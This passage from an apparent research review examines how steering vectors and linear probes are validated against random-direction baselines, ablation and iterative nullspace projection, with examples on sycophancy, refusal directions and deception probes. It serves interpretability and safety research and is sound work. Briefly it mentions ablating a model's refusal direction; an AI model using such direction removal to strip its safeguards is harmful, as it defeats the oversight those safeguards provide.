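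Here A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it well (correlation 0.979). Researchers can calculate A from the stored activations alone, so they can check a label-permuted baseline before running any steering.

### What the failed comparison means

The failure means that, by the standard set in advance, the learned vector did not stand out from vectors built from the same pairs with random labels. This does not show that the vector has no effect. Adding its negative changed the preference by −3.90, so nearly all of the effect depends on the vector's sign. A general disturbance would have moved the preference in the same direction with either sign.

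The failure doesn't invalidate the test either. The p-value is valid if each pair's difference would be equally likely to point either way when the labels and activations have no real link. But a family that contains near-copies of the learned vector can't show whether the vector is better than an unrelated one. The isotropic family is suited to that comparison, and the vector passed the test against it.

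Outperforming isotropic random directions is still weak evidence that the learned vector is special. When Luo, Liang and Xuan pooled all 960 random directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the learned vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Many quite different directions would therefore have looked successful. Even the isotropic directions raised the preference by 1.12 on average. Small pushes in opposite directions should have opposite effects and average out to near zero, so part of this rise probably comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

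None of the families could separate candour from starting the answer with "No", because in every pair used to build the vector, the candid answer began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector that merely favoured "No" would have had the same advantage over isotropic directions.

A second part of the test compared the learned vector with the random directions in the worst cases, using the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the bottom 5%. For the learned vector, this effect was −1.50, and the vector failed against all three families of random directions. The vector may reliably backfire on some questions, but this result is not strong evidence against it, because nobody had measured how often this part of the test would detect a vector that works.

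A negative result is hard to interpret unless some direction can pass the same test. Luo, Liang and Xuan ran four positive controls with 512 questions and 999 random directions per family. To pass, a vector's average and worst-case effects both had to beat every family of random directions. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

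These controls flipped signs differently, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. Balanced signs cancel the average difference exactly, so the resulting directions probably resemble the learned vector less than the original ones did. The controls show that a real effect can pass a test of this general kind, but the French vector might still have failed the version that the sycophancy vector failed. None of the three passing results still passed under a conservative analysis that allowed for small violations of the randomisation assumption.

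The most informative check on the sycophancy vectors compared two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. It used no random directions. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score of the correct answer in both Qwen and DeepSeek and on both measures, so a test with only those prompts would have looked like a success. But in three of those four cases, steering lowered the score of the correct answer when the user was right. The vectors seem to have made the models more inclined to contradict the user, whether or not the user was wrong.

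Results differed again for free-form answers. According to human raters, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points, although Qwen had the only score that passed both halves of the earlier test.

### Random controls in other steering studies

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength on separate data, then fixed them, which gave 109 interventions. On new questions with two possible answers, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4).

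Each intervention had three sets of 20 random directions as controls: isotropic directions of the same length, isotropic directions with the same side effect, and label-permuted directions. The average effect of each set was within half a percentage point of zero. Such averages are as poor a baseline for steering as they are for detection, because opposite draws tend to cancel out, so they don't show that this result is clearer than the one in *SteerCheck*.

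Comparing each intervention with the top of its own random range is more useful. The learned vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the same-length directions in 96% of interventions, that of the directions with matched side effects in 84%, and that of the label-permuted directions in 72% (only 53% in Llama 3.1). With 20 draws, that percentile lies between the two highest values, so Raj rightly treats these shares as descriptive. As in *SteerCheck*, the label-permuted directions were the hardest to beat, probably because they include near-copies of the learned vector here too.

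Raj also found that interventions with equal side effects on one kind of text can still do harm on another. The interventions had to keep losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. At a limit of 3 percentage points, they still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.2 points on average, although only 14 of 56 individual losses were statistically clear. In free-form writing, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering in either direction raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

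The way a test encodes its answers can matter as much as the random baseline. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with five random vectors of the same length. The steering vectors' average advantage was 4.94 standardised units with the original answer encoding and zero when the encoding was reversed. A vector can therefore outperform random vectors in one answer format without having the same effect on the behaviour in another.

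Random directions can also change behaviour considerably. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on stories to predict whether the next event would change a relationship between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction while it wrote new stories. The table shows the average share of events per story that changed a relationship, over 100 stories per condition. Steering strength is given in multiples of the normal spread of activations along the direction.

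| Strength | No steering | Random direction | Towards relationship events | Away from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 56.6% | 15.1% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 33.2% | 67.1% | 8.3% |

The random direction lowered the share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Using it as the baseline instead of no steering makes the upward effects larger and the downward ones smaller, but all four remain clear. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, so we don't know whether a drop of about 7 points is typical. Under the formula for Monte Carlo p-values, a comparison with a single random direction can't give a p-value below 0.5. The study's p-values below 0.001 measure uncertainty about the stories, not about the choice of random direction.

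In a smaller pilot, the same method failed on Gemma-4-31B, although the probe detected relationship events about as well there as in OLMo. At a strength of 8, steering in either direction lowered the share because most of the stories were incoherent. At 16 and 32, all of the steered stories were degenerate. If the researchers had steered only away from relationship events and not read the output, the lower share would have looked like successful control.

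### Detecting, steering and silencing

Many studies test only whether a direction can detect and steer a behaviour. One proposal for safety probes adds a third test, silencing, which removes the direction at every token and measures whether the behaviour becomes rarer. For a unit vector w, silencing replaces each activation h with h − (h·w)w, the one-direction case of the projection that Fomin used. If the behaviour continues unchanged, the direction was not necessary for it, however well it detects or steers.

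Ablating a direction can easily fail to suppress a behaviour, even when steering along that direction produces it. Suppose the behaviour depends on a direction u, and the learned direction w has a cosine of 0.3 with u because w also contains an unrelated feature such as formality. Adding a vector along w moves the activation along u by 30% of the vector's length, and a longer vector can make up the difference. Ablating w removes only 9% of the variation along u, the square of the cosine. The remaining 91% may be enough to sustain the behaviour, and the researcher can't increase the strength of an ablation to compensate.

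Isotropic random directions are an even weaker baseline for ablation than for steering. In d dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/d of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it changes almost nothing. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found that ablating learned concept directions reduced the separation between two classes of text by 66.3%, while ablating random directions reduced it by 0.07%. Henry notes that 0.07% is about what chance would give in a space of that size, and so doesn't treat the ratio between the two figures as a measure of effect size. Both figures also measure the separation of activations, not the model's behaviour.

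A fairer control ablates random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the learned one. Jiang did this for 32 combinations of task, model and layer, choosing random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Ablating them removed at most 0.4% of the models' above-chance accuracy. If ablating a probe's direction lowers accuracy by much more than that, the amount of variance removed can't explain the drop.

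### Refitting the probe

Jiang has a more basic objection to ablating a single direction, which is that the information often remains in the activations. As in the earlier example of two entries that both detect lies, suppose a model stores a variable y, either 0 or 1, twice:

h = (y, y)

A probe could read y from the first entry alone, giving the direction w = (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The original probe now outputs 0 for every example and fails, but a new probe trained on h′ can read y perfectly from the second entry.

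The ablation leaves y available, so it doesn't test whether the model can do without y. If the later layers use the first entry, the behaviour collapses. If they use the second, the behaviour continues, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use y.

Jiang tested this on models trained for three formal tasks. In the parity task, a model reads a string of bits and reports after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply nested a sequence of brackets is, and in the third task it combines a series of permutations. In 58 of 60 training runs, a new probe trained after the ablation was within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation.

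The models' own performance varied much more. On brackets, removing the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third. On parity and permutations, Jiang reports losses of 0 to 4.9%, though an appendix gives much larger losses for two of the parity models. The probe could still recover the answer in all these cases, so the losses, large or small, don't show whether the models needed it.

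Jiang concludes that ablating one direction does not test necessity. That is right for the variable, but ablation can still show that the output depends on the direction, if removing it does far more damage than removing comparable random directions. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues removed is an example. A single-direction ablation with good controls can therefore support the mechanism reading. A small loss is evidence only that the model doesn't need this direction, since the model may represent the behaviour along others.

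Technical mistakes can also produce a misleading zero effect. Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe and then convert its weights back, which can give a direction along which activations barely vary. In one pretrained model on the parity task, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% drop in performance from ablating it was uninformative. The probe and the ablation must also act on the same activations. Some software returns the last layer's output after an extra normalisation step, while the ablation changes it before that step.

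### Removing many directions

The remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this *iterative nullspace projection*:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

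In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier at first perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of the removal procedure, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same vectors still reached 85.0%, so the procedure had removed only the information that a linear classifier can use. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and might use what remains.

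Ablating the difference in means can sometimes remove all the linear information about a label in one step. In the (y, y) example, the difference in means is (1, 1), and ablating it leaves (0, 0) for every example. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares this single projection with 35 rounds of the iterative method on gender in word vectors. The two were similarly good at blocking linear classifiers, and the single projection changed the rest of the space less. Jiang's single-direction tests used probe weights, so the refitting objection may be less serious for a difference-in-means direction. Training a new probe after the ablation would show whether the label can still be predicted in each case.

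Amnesic probing combines the iterative method with a test of behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, which have 768 entries, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Without intervention, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

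| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
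| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start and end of a phrase well above the 59% that guessing would give, but removing this information did no harm. Part of speech clearly mattered. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations mattered too, but the fall from 94.1% to 7.1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost all the information, and accuracy fell nearly as far in the random control.

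They added a second control for correlated properties. After removing a property, they gave the model the correct label and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12-class part of speech, so the missing label could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed other useful information.

Probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much a property mattered (rank correlation 0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can carry easily readable information that its prediction doesn't depend on. The result also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for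 random directions.

### The corrected result

Jiang applied the iterative method inside running models, including two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the formal tasks. The loss is relative to chance:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Jiang removed up to 256 of the 768 directions and compared the result with removing random subspaces of the same size. The table gives averages over four training runs. On parity, where guessing gives 50%, a fall from 98% to 64% would be a loss of 0.71, measured as a fraction of the accuracy above chance.

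| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss from probe's directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On the parity task, removing the larger subspace eliminated most of these models' ability, with drops of 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces caused drops of less than 0.03. Removing a single direction had suggested that the models barely used the information the probe found. The contrast with random subspaces is much weaker on brackets, where removing 256 random directions already caused a drop of 0.42 in Pythia.

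The parity losses varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The removal was also incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs on the pretrained models brought the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss from removing the information completely. But the random subspaces were matched to the probe's only in the number of directions removed. Directions that a probe finds may carry more variance than random ones, and removing up to 256 of them may cause some of the loss by taking away other information the model needs, as happened with grammatical relations in BERT.

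By contrast, in one run of a smaller Mamba model on parity, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, close to chance, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The model may have kept the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Jiang removed whole subspaces only in models with at most 160 million parameters. Parity and bracket depth have exact labels at every position, but deception does not, and a probe trained on instructed lies may track the instruction instead. If so, iterative projection would remove the instruction from the activations, and the model would stop lying because it could no longer use the instruction.
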